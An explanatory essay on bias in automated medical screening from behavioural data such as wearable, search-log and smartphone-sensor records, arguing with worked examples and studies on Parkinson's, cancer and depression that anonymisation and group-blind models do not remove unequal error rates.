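# Bias in automated medical screening from everyday behavioural data, and whether anonymisation removes it

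## Screening, bias and anonymisation explained

Automated screening from behavioural data uses software to identify people who may be ill from records of their daily lives, such as search queries, phone movements, heart rate and sleep data from a smartwatch, speech recordings and social media posts. Companies mostly collect these records for non-medical purposes. The software sorts people without a diagnosis into those a doctor should examine and those who need no examination. It may make more mistakes about women than about men, or about poor people than about rich people. Algorithmic bias is a systematic difference between groups in how often a model errs or in which direction. Many people expect anonymous data to prevent this bias, because software that never receives a person's name or race would seem to have no basis for discriminating.

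A behavioural screen gives weaker evidence of disease than a clinical test because it relies on correlation, whereas a clinical test measures something tied to the disease with an instrument made for the purpose. The screen is also run on people who have reported no symptoms, while a doctor orders a test for a patient with a complaint. People with heart disease may walk less on average, but so do people with desk jobs. A phone in use at three in the morning can mean insomnia or a night shift. *Addressing Fairness, Bias, and Appropriate Use of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Fletcher, Nakeshimana and Olubeko, 2021) describes a lung-disease study in Pune, India, that used both a screen and clinical tests. The screen combined a phone questionnaire with a reading from a peak flow meter, an inexpensive device that the patient blows into. To check the screen's results, the researchers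 gave every participant a full set of lung function tests and had a chest physician make the diagnosis.

### From data collection to alert

My Heart Counts, a heart-health study that Stanford University has run through an iPhone app since 2015, has most of what a behavioural screen needs. In *OpenMHC*, Schuetz, Bai and colleagues (2026) released over 67 million hours of the study's phone and watch recordings from 11,894 participants, along with their questionnaire answers. They warn against treating their prediction tasks as screening or diagnosis, but a team building a heart-disease screen would start from similar data and run into the same defects. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, sort such defects by the stage at which they arise. Yfantidou, Sermpezis and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering Bias in Personal Informatics*,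 applied an extended version of that scheme to an earlier release of My Heart Counts.

The team's first problem is an unrepresentative sample. In the new release, 77.1% of the participants are men. In the earlier one, Yfantidou and colleagues counted about 0.2 women for every man, compared with roughly one in the American population. Suresh and Guttag call this *representation bias* and point out that even a perfectly drawn sample contains few examples from a small group. Wearable ownership also varies with socioeconomic status, according to *Learning Longitudinal Health Representations from EHR and Wearable Data* (2026). Some of the skew exists in the world before anyone samples it (*historical bias*). The World Health Organization reports that poorer people often have fewer safe places to be active, so a low step count partly reflects the neighbourhood.

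Sensors can also introduce bias, known as *measurement bias*. Apple's HealthKit, which supplies the app's data, does not record when a device is unused. A day with few steps may be a day in bed or a day when the phone stayed on the desk, and Schuetz and colleagues had to write rules of thumb to guess which. This problem probably does not affect everyone equally. Phones miss the steps that people take without them, watches miss fewer, and Yfantidou and colleagues found watch data for 46% of the men but only 28% of the women. A screen that treats a low count as a warning sign would therefore tend to raise more false alarms among women. Medical instruments can have measurement bias too. Barbosa da Silva, Birminghamm and colleagues (2026), in *Bias-Mitigated AI as a Foundation for Resilient and Effective Health Systems*, cite the pulse oximeter, a clip that measures blood oxygen through the skin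 and reads too high on dark skin.

Next the team needs labels, the recorded outcomes that the model will learn to predict. My Heart Counts participants reported their own medical conditions, and their answers carry the date of the survey, not the diagnosis. Someone with undiagnosed heart disease enters the training data as healthy. If doctors overlook a disease more often in one group, the model learns to overlook it there too. Suresh and Guttag cite conditions identified through self-reported pain, which doctors more often misdiagnose or miss in women. A badly chosen label can skew a system on its own, as it did in an American algorithm for allocating extra care. Faulty labels are also the hardest defect to notice, because the usual error counts treat them as the truth.

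Training usually fits a single model for everybody to these pairs of recordings and labels. This causes *aggregation bias* when the same reading means different things in different groups. For example, HbA1c, the blood value doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes, differs in complex ways between ethnic groups and between the sexes. A single model of diabetic complications may therefore not work especially well for any group, even if the training data includes equal numbers from each.

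The trained model produces a score, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which the app sends an alert. The choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Fletcher and colleagues contrast a false alarm for strep throat, which means a needless course of antibiotics, with one for HIV, which can mean stigma and serious distress. The team will also want to test the model before release. If the test participants come from the same cohort, about three-quarters of them will again be men, and a single overall performance score will mostly reflect how well the model does on men.

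After release, the alerts go to people unlike those in the study. An insurer's elderly customers may end up using an app trained on data from iPhone owners who volunteered for heart research. *FairTune* (2025), a study of models that estimate heart rate from a wearable's light sensor, found that fairness gaps changed differently when a model moved between consumer settings than when it moved between consumer and clinical ones. A fairness check on the original users is therefore poor evidence of how fair the model will be for new users.

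A remedy for one of these defects can be useless against another. Suresh and Guttag imagine two engineers. One finds that a smile detector misses women's smiles, collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. The other finds that a hiring model scores women too low and collects more records of women, but the model does not improve, because its labels are human ratings of candidates and the new ratings are biased in the same way. Anonymisation can fail for a similar reason. Deleting a column changes what goes into the model, but not who joined the study, whether the phone was on the desk, or whether a doctor had ever made the diagnosis.

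### Counting the errors

In a hypothetical example, a screening test flags anyone who averages fewer than 4,000 steps a day. It is used on two groups, A and B, each with 1,000 people, 100 of whom are ill.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 80 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Ill people missed | 20 | 60 |
| Healthy people flagged | 90 of 900 | 45 of 900 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 40% |
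| False-positive rate | 10% | 5% |
| Positive predictive value | 80 of 170 (47%) | 40 of 85 (47%) |
| Accuracy | 89% | 89.5% |

*Sensitivity* is the share of ill people whom the screen flags. The *false-positive rate* is the share of healthy people whom it flags. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged people who are ill, and *accuracy* is the share of all people whom the screen sorts correctly. The positive predictive value is 47% in both groups, so a doctor who sees only the flagged patients would find the screen equally trustworthy in each. The screen is slightly more accurate in group B, but it misses 60 ill people there, compared with 20 in group A.

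Predictive value also depends on how common the illness is. With sensitivity *s*, false-positive rate *r* and a share *p* of people who are ill, it equals *sp* / (*sp* + *r*(1 − *p*)). Group A's figures give 47% when one person in ten is ill. If one in a hundred is ill, the same sensitivity and false-positive rate give about 7%, or eight ill people among 107 flagged. Behavioural screens cover general populations, where most illnesses are rare, so their predictive value is usually low. Accuracy is misleading in such populations. As Fletcher and colleagues observe, when 1% of patients have a disease, a program that labels everyone healthy is 99% accurate but finds none of the patients who are ill.

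All of these figures are for one threshold. The *AUC* (area under the curve) covers every possible threshold, because the curve plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. It is the chance that a randomly chosen ill person gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen healthy one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. Since the AUC depends only on how the screen ranks people, it can fail to reflect the kind of gap shown in the table. Suppose group B is just like group A except that its members work on their feet, which adds the same number of steps to everyone's day. The ranking within B is then the same as in A, and so is the AUC. But the fixed cut-off of 4,000 steps now flags fewer people in B, both ill and healthy. A higher cut-off for B would restore group A's figures of 80 ill people found and 90 false alarms.

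The Pune study found a real gap of this sort. For chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways, the AUC was 0.936 for women and 0.885 for men, and it hardly changed when Fletcher and colleagues varied the share of women in the training data from a half to an eighth. About 55% of the men in the study smoked and none of the women did, which they hypothesise made the men a more mixed group and harder to predict. Because they were not free to use a separate model for each sex, they set the threshold where the two curves cross, which gave about 89% accuracy for both but slightly worse results for the women. They needed to know each patient's sex to find that point, but not to run the screen afterwards.

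Equal treatment in such a table can mean that the screen flags the same share of each group, that it has the same sensitivity in each, or that both its sensitivity and its false-positive rate match across groups. These definitions conflict when an illness is more common in one group and the screen is imperfect, which is nearly always the case. In the step-count example, however, the illness is equally common in A and B, so the conflict does not justify the 60 missed people.

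Deleting the names from the records doesn't change who the rule flags, because it uses only step counts. Deleting the column that shows who belongs to group A and who to group B doesn't change the result either. The rule still flags the same 255 people and misses the same 60 in group B. But without that column, nobody can work out the table or set a different cut-off for group B.

### Three operations called anonymisation

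People use "anonymisation" for at least three different operations, and much of the disagreement about whether it helps seems to come from confusing them.

*De-identification* protects privacy by removing names, addresses and other details that show who a record belongs to. Techniques such as k-anonymity and differential privacy provide mathematical guarantees of that privacy. The My Heart Counts release is de-identified, but it can still include a participant's sex and age because researchers need them.

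*Group-blind modelling* means the model does not get the group attribute as an input. The attribute may stay in the dataset for checking results later. Computer scientists often call this "fairness through unawareness".

*Attribute suppression* alters the data, or the model's internal representation of them, so that nobody can infer the group any more. The representation is usually an *embedding*, the list of numbers into which a model turns a recording or a week of data. Of the three operations, only this one tries to remove what the other columns reveal about the group. It also carries a medical risk that the other two mostly lack. Suresh and Guttag think predictions that are independent of the group may make sense in hiring but would be inappropriate in a medical application where sex and race can help explain a patient's symptoms. Similarly, erasing every trace of age from a heart recording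 may also erase some signs of heart disease.

Anonymisation can hide who someone is without hiding which group they belong to, because millions of people may share that group. A week of step counts without a name may be impossible to trace to anyone but still be recognisable as coming from a man in his seventies. De-identification succeeds if nobody can single him out. Bias concerns what happens to men in their seventies on average, which does not depend on knowing who each man is.

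### Why the group stays in the data

Group-blind modelling removes the group itself, so the model has no direct access to it, but the predictions can still depend on the group. Write *X* for the recordings, *G* for the group and *f*(*X*) for the prediction, with 1 for a flag. The prediction is *independent* of the group when the chance of a flag is the same in each group, P(*f*(*X*) = 1 | *G* = A) = P(*f*(*X*) = 1 | *G* = B). If the recordings differ between the groups, there is no reason to expect this. In the step-count example, the chance is 17% in A and 8.5% in B. The flag therefore carries information about the group, since two-thirds of the flagged people belong to A although A is only half of the population.

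Training pushes a model towards using the parts of *X* that are related to the group, though by luck it could rely only on unrelated parts. Johnson calls this the "Proxy Problem" in *Algorithmic Bias*, a philosophical study comparing machine and human bias. Training favours whatever best predicts the label. If group membership predicts the label and an engineer blocks it, the model tends to use a *proxy* instead, a variable that carries information about the missing one, as a postcode does about race in a segregated city. Johnson adds that blocking the proxies as well tends to reduce accuracy, because the best available indicators are often proxies for the group too. On this view, the problem has no purely algorithmic fix.

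Proxies are hard to avoid in behavioural data because nearly everything in a recording can act as one. Schuetz and colleagues used several models to predict participants' characteristics from the sensor recordings. For demographic attributes, the best model cut the error by 47% compared with a simple linear baseline. For medical conditions, no model beat the baseline, which had the participants' age, sex and body mass index as extra inputs. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that much of the information about illness in these recordings overlapped with the information in age, sex and weight.

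Yfantidou and colleagues tested group-blindness by training a neural network to predict the next day's step total from 48 hours of step counts, once with attributes such as gender, age and diabetes among the inputs and once without. They then compared how often the network predicted high activity for each group. Leaving the attributes out did not equalise these rates, and the widest gap was between people with and without diabetes. That gap does not necessarily mean the predictions were wrong, because if people with diabetes really do walk less, a lower prediction for them can be correct. The researchers' measure assumes that every group is equally able to be active. The failure was clearer when they tuned a version of the network to the diabetic users alone, and it gave low activity goals to all of them, including the active ones.

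Even if a screen's predictions are fully independent of group, its error rates can still differ between groups. Suppose somebody adjusts the step-count screen until it flags 170 people in group B, the same number as in A, but the extra 85 are all healthy. The predictions are now independent of group because the flag rates are equal, but the screen still misses 60 ill people in B.

### Prejudice in a reader and patterns in data

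Experience with human readers gives people good reason to believe that anonymity prevents discrimination. An examiner who doesn't know who wrote a paper cannot mark it down because of the writer's name. Johnson (2024), in *Varieties of Bias*, imagines a woman called Mary who applies to several graduate programmes in mathematics. One evaluator openly believes that women are worse at abstract thought. Another sincerely believes in equality but still finds Mary less suitable, for reasons that would not survive questioning. The second case is what psychologists usually mean by *implicit bias*, an association that a person does not notice or would disown. Both evaluators are reacting to Mary's gender, which they could not do if her file did not reveal it. Software can depend on such cues too. In 1988 Britain's Commission for Racial Equality, a public body, found that a program for sifting applicants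 to St George's Hospital Medical School in London, modelled on the staff's choices, unfairly rejected women and people with non-European names. Hiding the names from that program would have removed at least one of the cues it used.

Implicit bias in data works differently, because it doesn't require anyone to hold a prejudiced attitude. Fletcher and colleagues use the term for unforeseen correlations between variables, such as a patient's postcode and income. Johnson illustrates it with a toy program that guesses whether someone is good with computers by finding the five most similar people in its records and taking a majority vote. If the older people in the records are mostly bad with computers, the program will classify the next older person that way, even though its code contains no rule about age. The results stay much the same if age is replaced with trust in a television channel whose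 viewers are mostly old. Johnson suspects that some human bias also comes from how a person generalises from past cases, without any stored stereotype, so the psychological and statistical senses may be less distinct than they look. The difference still matters for anonymisation, because hiding a name stops the prejudice it triggers but leaves correlations that are spread through the whole recording.

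One evaluator of Mary's applications deliberately hides gender and goes by standardised test scores alone. Johnson argues that this evaluator may still be biased against women if unequal access to test preparation explains the lower scores. Others would say that an evaluator who reads the scores honestly has done nothing wrong, and that the schools are at fault. This disagreement over the word "bias" matters less for a medical screen, because anyone who has reliable diagnoses and knows which group each person belongs to can count the people it missed in each group.

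Human prejudice can also enter automated screening long before the data is anonymised. Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés (2025), in *Bias by Design*, cite research on pain treatment in which women received less effective relief than men, fewer opioid prescriptions and more referrals to mental health care. The doctors who made those decisions knew they were treating women. If their prescriptions and referrals later serve as labels for a model, removing the patients' names does not change the decisions the model learns from.

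## Screening search-engine users for cancer and Parkinson's disease

Researchers who screen search-engine users usually have no medical records to learn from, so they rely on what people type. To improve its search engine, Bing, Microsoft logs the text of each query, the results a person clicks on and the path of the mouse pointer across the page. Researchers receive these logs with a random number in place of each user's name. They can see that the same person searched for "hands shaking" in March and "loss of smell" in June, but not who that person was.

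### How mouse movements become a risk score

Parkinson's disease is a progressive brain disorder that causes tremor, stiffness and slow movement, and it affects how people use a computer mouse. In *Detecting Parkinson's Disease from interactions with a search engine*, Allerhand, Youngmann and colleagues (2018) tried to detect the disease in Bing data from January 2016 to April 2017. They counted as patients the 281 users who had typed phrases such as "I have Parkinson" or "my Parkinson". Their healthy controls were 163 people who had searched about a husband's or wife's Parkinson's, since a patient's spouse is likely to be of similar age and income.

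The researchers reduced each search session to a list of measurements, including the pointer's speed, the number of shakes, the number of spelling mistakes and the time before the person first did anything on the results page. They also trained a neural network to predict where the pointer would go next and when, and used its internal state at the end of each session as extra input. A second model scored each session for signs of Parkinson's, and a user counted as positive if more than half of their sessions scored above 0.5. The AUC was 0.92, against 0.87 without the neural network's state.

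Mouse cursor movements seem to reflect hand tremor. White and Horvitz (2019), in *Population-scale hand tremor analysis via anonymized mouse cursor signals*, had 1,000 volunteers click on targets and detected tremor in 73% of those who reported a hand tremor and 3% of the rest. The equipment may also affect the results. *Quantifying device type and handedness biases in a remote Parkinson's disease AI-powered assessment* (2025) examines how far a mouse-and-keyboard test depends on the user's device and on which hand they use.

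Allerhand and colleagues mention in passing that choosing spouses as controls usually leaves a difference in sex between patients and controls. If most of the patients are men, most of their spouses will be women. A model could then do well partly by telling men's mouse movements from women's, and it would tend to flag healthy men and miss women who are ill. The AUC can't reveal this, because the test group has the same imbalance.

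*Detecting neurodegenerative disorders from web search signals* (White, Doraiswamy and Horvitz, 2018) covered 31.3 million people who had searched for symptoms of Parkinson's over 18 months. The study counted as patients the 703 who had also typed something like "just diagnosed with parkinsons", and everyone else as healthy. The strongest signals were repeated queries and tremor in the pointer. The model also received each user's age and sex, as guessed by other Bing software, and gave both some weight, so it was not group-blind. Its AUC was 0.94 with all 18 months of data and 0.82 with six.

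### How many of the flagged people are ill

White and colleagues report the model's sensitivity at four false-positive rates. The table applies these figures to 100,000 people over 60, about 1,000 (1%) of whom have Parkinson's.

| False-positive rate | Sensitivity | Ill people flagged | Healthy people flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 94.2% | 942 | 19,800 | 4.5% |
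| 10% | 83.1% | 831 | 9,900 | 7.7% |
| 1% | 42.0% | 420 | 990 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 34.6% | 346 | 99 | 78% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the screen would flag 1,410 people, of whom 420 would be ill. In the general population, where about 0.3% have the disease, only 11% of the people flagged at the same setting would be ill. At the strictest setting, more than three-quarters of the people flagged would be ill, but the screen would miss two-thirds of patients.

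All of this assumes that the 703 are typical patients, which is doubtful. If Parkinson's was as common among the 31.3 million users as in the general population, about 94,000 of them had it, and nearly all of those were counted as healthy. At the strictest setting, the model flagged about 31,300 of the users counted as healthy. If it had caught 34.6% of the patients among them, it would have flagged about 32,500 patients alone, more than the total it flagged in that group. So either the disease was rarer among these users, or the model finds fewer of the patients who don't mention a diagnosis in their searches. The second seems quite likely, because people who mention their diagnosis in a search probably also search about the disease more.

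Youngmann, Allerhand and colleagues (2019), in *A machine learning algorithm successfully screens for Parkinson's in web users*, applied the mouse-and-keyboard classifier outside the laboratory. They trained it on the same 281 patients and 163 spouses, then ran it on 1,490,987 Bing users over 40, without using the text of their queries. They set it to an estimated sensitivity of 45% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and assumed that 0.75% of the users had Parkinson's, which gives a positive predictive value of 25%. The classifier flagged 17,843 people. On those estimates, about 4,500 of them had Parkinson's and about 13,400 were false positives.

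The false-positive rate of 1% was estimated from 163 controls, so it reflects only one or two people. The large run gives it some support, because the classifier flagged 1.2% of all users and so can't have flagged much more than 1.2% of the healthy ones. The sensitivity estimate has no comparable support. If the classifier finds half as many patients as the researchers estimated, the predictive value falls to about 14%.

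Youngmann and colleagues also tested the classifier on people more likely to have Parkinson's. It flagged 5.3% of 1,064 users who had mentioned a risk factor, such as loss of smell or a sibling with the disease, and 64.4% of 804 users who had searched for treatments or other medical information about it. They count this as validation, and a working screen should flag more people as risk rises. But 64.4% is oddly high, because a classifier with a sensitivity of 45% should flag at most about 45% of a group even if everyone in it is ill. Perhaps the sensitivity is higher in this group, or perhaps the classifier also responds to something else these users share, such as being older than the average user. The researchers couldn't check by examining users or looking up diagnoses, because the study was fully anonymous.

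They published no error rates by sex or age, although they had users' ages from the dates of birth people give when registering with Bing, and used them to select people over 40.

### Who tells a search engine about an illness

Selecting patients by what they type into a search engine over-represents people who write long queries, because a query that reveals a diagnosis has about 13 words, while the average Bing query has about three. *Demographic differences in search engine use with implications for cohort selection* (Yom-Tov, 2018) compared men's and women's queries in a sample of 5.5 million that Americans typed into Bing on one day in March 2018. Queries of two to four words were about 5% more common among men, while women made about 25% more queries of ten words or more. Five weeks of data from a consumer panel, whose members used several search engines, gave nearly the same result,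 so the difference is not limited to Bing. Younger people also wrote slightly longer queries, but income made no difference.

Yom-Tov then collected all the Bing queries from that month in which the user claimed to have one of 5,521 medical conditions. Women made 50% more of these queries than their share of the population would predict, and men made 36.2% fewer. These figures can both be correct only if women were about 42% of the comparison population, presumably Bing's users, and made about 63% of the queries. The peer-reviewed version, *Demographic differences in search engine use with implications for cohort selection* (2019), gives the figure for women as 53% more.

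Some of that excess reflects women having more to disclose rather than bias, since the ten conditions disclosed most often include pregnancy and yeast infection. Yom-Tov's comparison for individual cancers is better evidence because it takes account of who gets the disease. Across the 18 cancers with at least 20 disclosing users, the ratio of men to women in the queries rose only about half as fast as the known ratio among patients. A team that builds a cancer screen from these queries would therefore have too few men to learn from, particularly for cancers that mostly affect men. The relationship was loose, however, with the known ratio explaining about a third of the variation in the query ratio.

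Older people write shorter queries, which should make them less likely to disclose an illness, but they disclosed illnesses more often than their share of all queries would suggest. Yom-Tov thinks this is perhaps partly because they are ill more often. A cohort with many old people may therefore represent patients better than one that matches the search engine's users. According to the 2019 version, however, the cohorts were highly skewed in both sex and age compared with known patient populations.

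The same version shows that a disease model trained on a skewed cohort can perform better for some groups than for others. The model doesn't always perform worse for the smaller group. In the Pune lung study, the share of women in the training data made hardly any difference. Skew may matter more with search data, because a lung test measures roughly the same thing in everyone, whereas a search model learns from how people write. If men with cancer tend to type "blood in stool" and women tend to describe the same symptom in a sentence, a model trained mostly on women's searches may miss cancer in men.

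### Other ways to find the patients

Researchers can supplement self-disclosures with other information. Soldaini and Yom-Tov (2017), in *Inferring individual attributes from search engine queries and auxiliary information*, present an algorithm that finds people with a shared trait among anonymous users. For cancer, they combined data from self-disclosing users with regional figures on how common the disease is. If certain searches are typical of patients, they should be more frequent where there are more patients, so the regional figures help to identify people who are probably ill but never said so. The resulting cohort was larger and more varied. The queries of self-disclosing users also differed substantially from those of other probable patients, which is another reason to doubt that the 703 in the Parkinson's study were typical. In a 2019 comparison, Yom-Tov found that cohorts built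 with such additional information were less skewed than those based on disclosures alone, though they still contain no confirmed diagnoses.

In *Screening for cancer using a learning Internet advertising system* (2018), Yom-Tov placed advertisements on Bing for people who searched for the symptoms or diagnosis of breast, colon or lung cancer. Anyone who clicked could fill in a questionnaire that British family doctors use to decide whether to refer a patient to a cancer specialist. The study labelled people by their questionnaire results, so someone who would never type "I have cancer" could still count as a suspected case. But they had to search for the cancer or its symptoms, click on the advertisement, finish the questionnaire and agree to take part, and each step selects people differently. For instance, women were twice as likely as men to click on the breast cancer advertisements, but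 equally likely to click on those for colon and lung cancer.

The final sample was 308 people who had given consent and had at least two weeks of search history. A model that used their past queries, age and sex to predict a worrying questionnaire result reached an AUC of 0.64 (0.66 in the paper's results section). That is far below the Parkinson's figures, but the task was harder because the model had to distinguish between people who were all worried enough to search for cancer. Separate models reached 0.74 for colon cancer, 0.56 for lung cancer and 0.50 for breast cancer, which is no better than guessing. These differences are rough because the sample was so small.

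The most heavily weighted words included "colon" and "pain", but also "college", "joe", "boots" and "movie". Yom-Tov hypothesises that such words are typical of particular demographic groups or habits. If so, they are proxies, and a model that isn't given users' ages could still use "college" to identify young people.

In a second experiment, Yom-Tov ran the advertisements on Google and reported each worrying questionnaire result to its advertising system, which learned to find more such people. By the last ten days, about 11% of those who clicked had a worrying result, up from almost none at the start. Yom-Tov warns that the system may have concentrated on one part of the population. An outside researcher would struggle to check this, because Google's software selects who sees an advertisement and the experimenter had no access to past searches.

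Hospitals can supply real diagnoses if patients agree to share their search histories. Downing, Tramontozzi and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis*, reviewed 40 studies that confirmed diagnoses through another dataset or the patients themselves. In one, 235 women at a London hospital gave researchers their Google histories, and a model separated malignant from benign tumours with an AUC of 0.82 among women who often searched for health topics. Samples collected this way are small, and Downing and colleagues point out that asking patients to consent and donate their data can itself introduce bias. None of the 40 studies tested whether this kind of screening is clinically useful.

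### The case for anonymous logs

Researchers in the log studies saw only numbered users, but the data were still skewed. The skew arises when a man with cancer doesn't type "I have cancer", before anyone replaces his name with a number. Anonymity contributes to the problem because, without names, researchers can't link searches to medical records, which is the main reason they depend on self-disclosure.

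Yom-Tov and Cherlow (2020), in *Ethical Challenges and Opportunities Associated With the Ability to Perform Medical Screening*, nevertheless argue that anonymised data may be preferable to identifiable data used with consent. Yom-Tov worked for Microsoft, which owns Bing, and Cherlow is a rabbi. They doubt that consent means much on a search engine. In a sample of about 116 million users, only 0.05% opened the terms of use in a month, and most people would probably click through a pop-up without thinking. Anonymity also spares researchers a dilemma familiar from genetics, where a scientist studying one disease discovers that a participant has another, because researchers can't warn someone they can't identify. An ethics committee would approve the research on the public's behalf, which Yom-Tov and Cherlow admit is imperfect, since search-engine users live in many countries with different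 norms.

Yom-Tov and Cherlow make a reasonable case about privacy and consent. They treat representativeness as a separate problem, and don't present anonymity as a cure for bias. Search logs leave out many poor people, because internet access ranges from almost nobody in some countries to almost everybody in others. People who are online also use search engines differently depending on their age and sex. Only about 16% of users search for their symptoms before a diagnosis, so a screen that needs such searches can't find more than about 16% of patients, however well it does among the people who search. If that figure holds for Parkinson's, the 42% sensitivity that White and colleagues measured among symptom searchers amounts to about 7% of all patients. Yom-Tov and Cherlow worry that patients the screen misses might put off seeing a doctor, because they assume the search engine would have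 warned them.

Replacing names with random numbers doesn't guarantee privacy either. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names, and *New York Times* reporters identified one woman from her searches. Yom-Tov and Cherlow conclude from the leak that a malicious researcher could identify a small number of people in such data. The company that holds the logs may be able to identify many more, such as those who registered under their real names.

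Anonymous logs can also make bias harder to measure. White and Horvitz wanted to compare tremor by age and sex, but had to rely on Bing's guesses of both, which its software makes from users' searches and clicks. The guesses were available for only 11% of the users with a tremor and were right about 80% of the time. Errors this frequent can make a gap between groups look smaller than it is. Suppose a screen finds 80% of ill men and 40% of ill women, and the audit assigns one person in five to the wrong sex at random. With equal numbers of ill men and women, the measured sensitivities would be 72% and 48%, a gap of 24 points instead of 40.

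Researchers who recruit participants directly can ask them their sex, age and ethnicity. *Validation of remote multimodal AI screening for Parkinson disease across diverse settings* (2026) describes a web-based test in which people smile, tap their fingers and read a sentence aloud in front of a webcam. Across eight studies with 1,865 participants, 670 of whom had Parkinson's, its performance was stable across sex, age and ethnicity. Its false-positive rate of 22 to 29% is much higher than the rates reported for the search-log models. Among people over 60, only about 3 or 4% of those it flagged would have the disease.

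## Predicting depression from smartphone sensors

Depression can change how people sleep, how often they leave home and how they use their phones, and a smartphone records traces of all three. Studies that try to detect depression from these traces usually recruit volunteers, who install an app and answer questions about their symptoms, age and income.

According to Adler, Stamatis and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring algorithmic bias to analyze the reliability of AI tools*, early models predicted depression about as accurately as general practitioners in small groups of similar people, but did little better than chance in larger, more varied groups. *PULSE* (2026) cites a similar result for 18 algorithms on four datasets, where many predictions were near chance when a model was tested on a dataset it had not been trained on. Most studies are too small or too narrowly tested to reveal this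 problem. The median study of this kind has about 60 participants, and only 2% of studies test their model on outside data, according to *Artificial intelligence in psychiatry*, a review from July 2026. Adler and colleagues suspected that the models fail because the same behaviour can accompany depression in one group and good health in another.

### A group-blind model of 650 people

The data came from a study that the US National Institute of Mental Health funded between 2019 and 2021. Android owners across the United States installed an app that, for 16 weeks, recorded their location every five minutes and logged each screen unlock. From these records the researchers calculated more than 30 measures for each two-week period, including time spent at home, the variety of places visited, the regularity of daily movement and the amount of phone use each morning. They estimated sleep from the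 screen unlocks.

Every three weeks, the participants answered the PHQ-8, a questionnaire about eight symptoms of depression over the previous two weeks. Each answer scores from 0 to 3, and the researchers counted a total of 10 or more as depression. The label is therefore based on self-report, not a doctor's diagnosis. The final data consisted of 3,900 two-week samples, six from each of 650 people. Depression was present in 46% of the samples, because the study had recruited extra people with symptoms.

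The best model was a random forest, which averages the votes of many decision trees. It was group-blind, meaning it received the phone measures but not the person's age, sex, race, income, insurance or employment. The researchers trained it on 80% of the participants and tested it on the other 20%, rotating the groups until they had tested everyone. The AUC was only 0.55, meaning the model ranked a depressed person above a healthy one 55% of the time.

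### Comparing scores between groups

A model can rank people correctly within every group and still misrank people from different groups. Suppose it gives these risk scores to four people, one depressed and one healthy person in each of two groups.

| | Depressed person's score | Healthy person's score | AUC within the group | Group's depressed against others' healthy | Group's healthy against others' depressed |
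|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Unemployed | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The depressed person scores higher than the healthy one in both groups, so the AUC within each group is a perfect 1. But the depressed employed person scores below the healthy unemployed one, so any single threshold low enough to flag the first will also flag the second. The model correctly ranks three of the four possible pairs of a depressed and a healthy person, so its overall AUC is 0.75.

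Adler and colleagues calculated all three kinds of AUC in the table for every group with at least 15 people. A low AUC for a group's depressed members against healthy people outside the group means the model ranks those members too low, so a screen would tend to miss them. A low AUC for the group's healthy members against depressed outsiders means the model ranks them too high, so a screen would tend to raise false alarms.

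With only two groups, the same mistakes appear in both cross-group measures, once for each group, which is why the zeros in the table describe a single pair of people. The same thing happens in the real data. The AUC of 0.52 for depressed men against healthy women is repeated for healthy women against depressed men, and the two results should be counted as a single finding.

### Whom the model ranked too high or too low

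The model did worst on healthy unemployed people, giving them a higher risk score than depressed people from other employment groups in 62% of pairs (an AUC of 0.38). For healthy people with family incomes below $20,000, the equivalent figure was 58% (an AUC of 0.42). The model ranked depressed people who were better off too low. A depressed employed person scored higher than a healthy person from another employment group only 43% of the time, and a depressed person with a family income of $100,000 or more scored higher than a healthy person with a lower income only 45% of the time. The model also tended to rank older people too high, and young adults and men too low.

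The researchers worry that overestimating risk among healthy poor people could take mental health care away from others who need it. They also worry about underestimating risk in men, who are already less likely than women to seek treatment and may become even less likely to do so after a falsely reassuring score.

Some of this misranking could occur even in a useful model. If depression is more common among unemployed people, a model can reasonably give all of them higher scores, and some healthy unemployed people will then rank above depressed employed people. But differences in depression rates matched the misranking in only some groups, and they can't explain why the model also failed within groups.

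Within-group AUC was 0.46 among unemployed people and in the poorest families, 0.45 among uninsured people and 0.50 among Black participants. In these groups the scores were no better than chance at separating depressed people from healthy ones. In the earlier step-count example, a separate cut-off for group B was enough to find as many ill people there as in group A. That fix only works if the scores rank people correctly within the group, and here they did not.

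### The same behaviour in different lives

To find out why, Adler and colleagues compared how the model used each behaviour with how that behaviour related to depression in each group. The table shows some of the reversals they found. A negative number means that people with more of the behaviour were less often depressed, and a positive number means they were more often depressed.

| Behaviour | Less depression | More depression |
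|---|---|---|
| Morning phone use | Aged 18 to 25 (−0.77) | Aged 65 to 74 (+0.60) |
| Regular daily movement | Employed (−0.16) | On disability (+0.44) |
| Variety of places visited | Family income $60,000 to $99,999 (−0.34) | Family income below $20,000 (+0.35) |
| Share of time spent travelling | Insured (−0.15) | Uninsured (+0.32) |

These are logistic regression coefficients on a standardised scale. The −0.77 means that, among the youngest adults, one standard deviation more morning phone use was associated with roughly half the odds of depression. In the oldest group shown, the same increase was associated with nearly twice the odds.

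The model generally treated morning phone use and mobility as signs of lower risk. Greater mobility did indicate lower risk among employed, insured and middle-income people, who made up much of the sample, but uninsured people who travelled more were more often depressed. A group-blind model has no direct way to apply different rules to insured and uninsured people.

Groups also differ in how much they engage in a behaviour, and this causes a different error. Adults under 26 used their phones more in the morning than people aged 65 to 74. Because the model associated morning use with low risk, it tended to give young adults lower scores whether or not they were depressed. A lower threshold for young adults could compensate for this. However, changing the threshold cannot correct the error when a behaviour's relationship to depression is reversed in one group. That requires either a separate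 model for the group or a model that takes group membership as an input.

The direction of such errors is hard to predict. Adler and colleagues introduce their hypothesis with an imaginary tool that ranks older people's risk of depression too low because it treats heavy phone use as a warning sign, but the real model ranked their risk too high.

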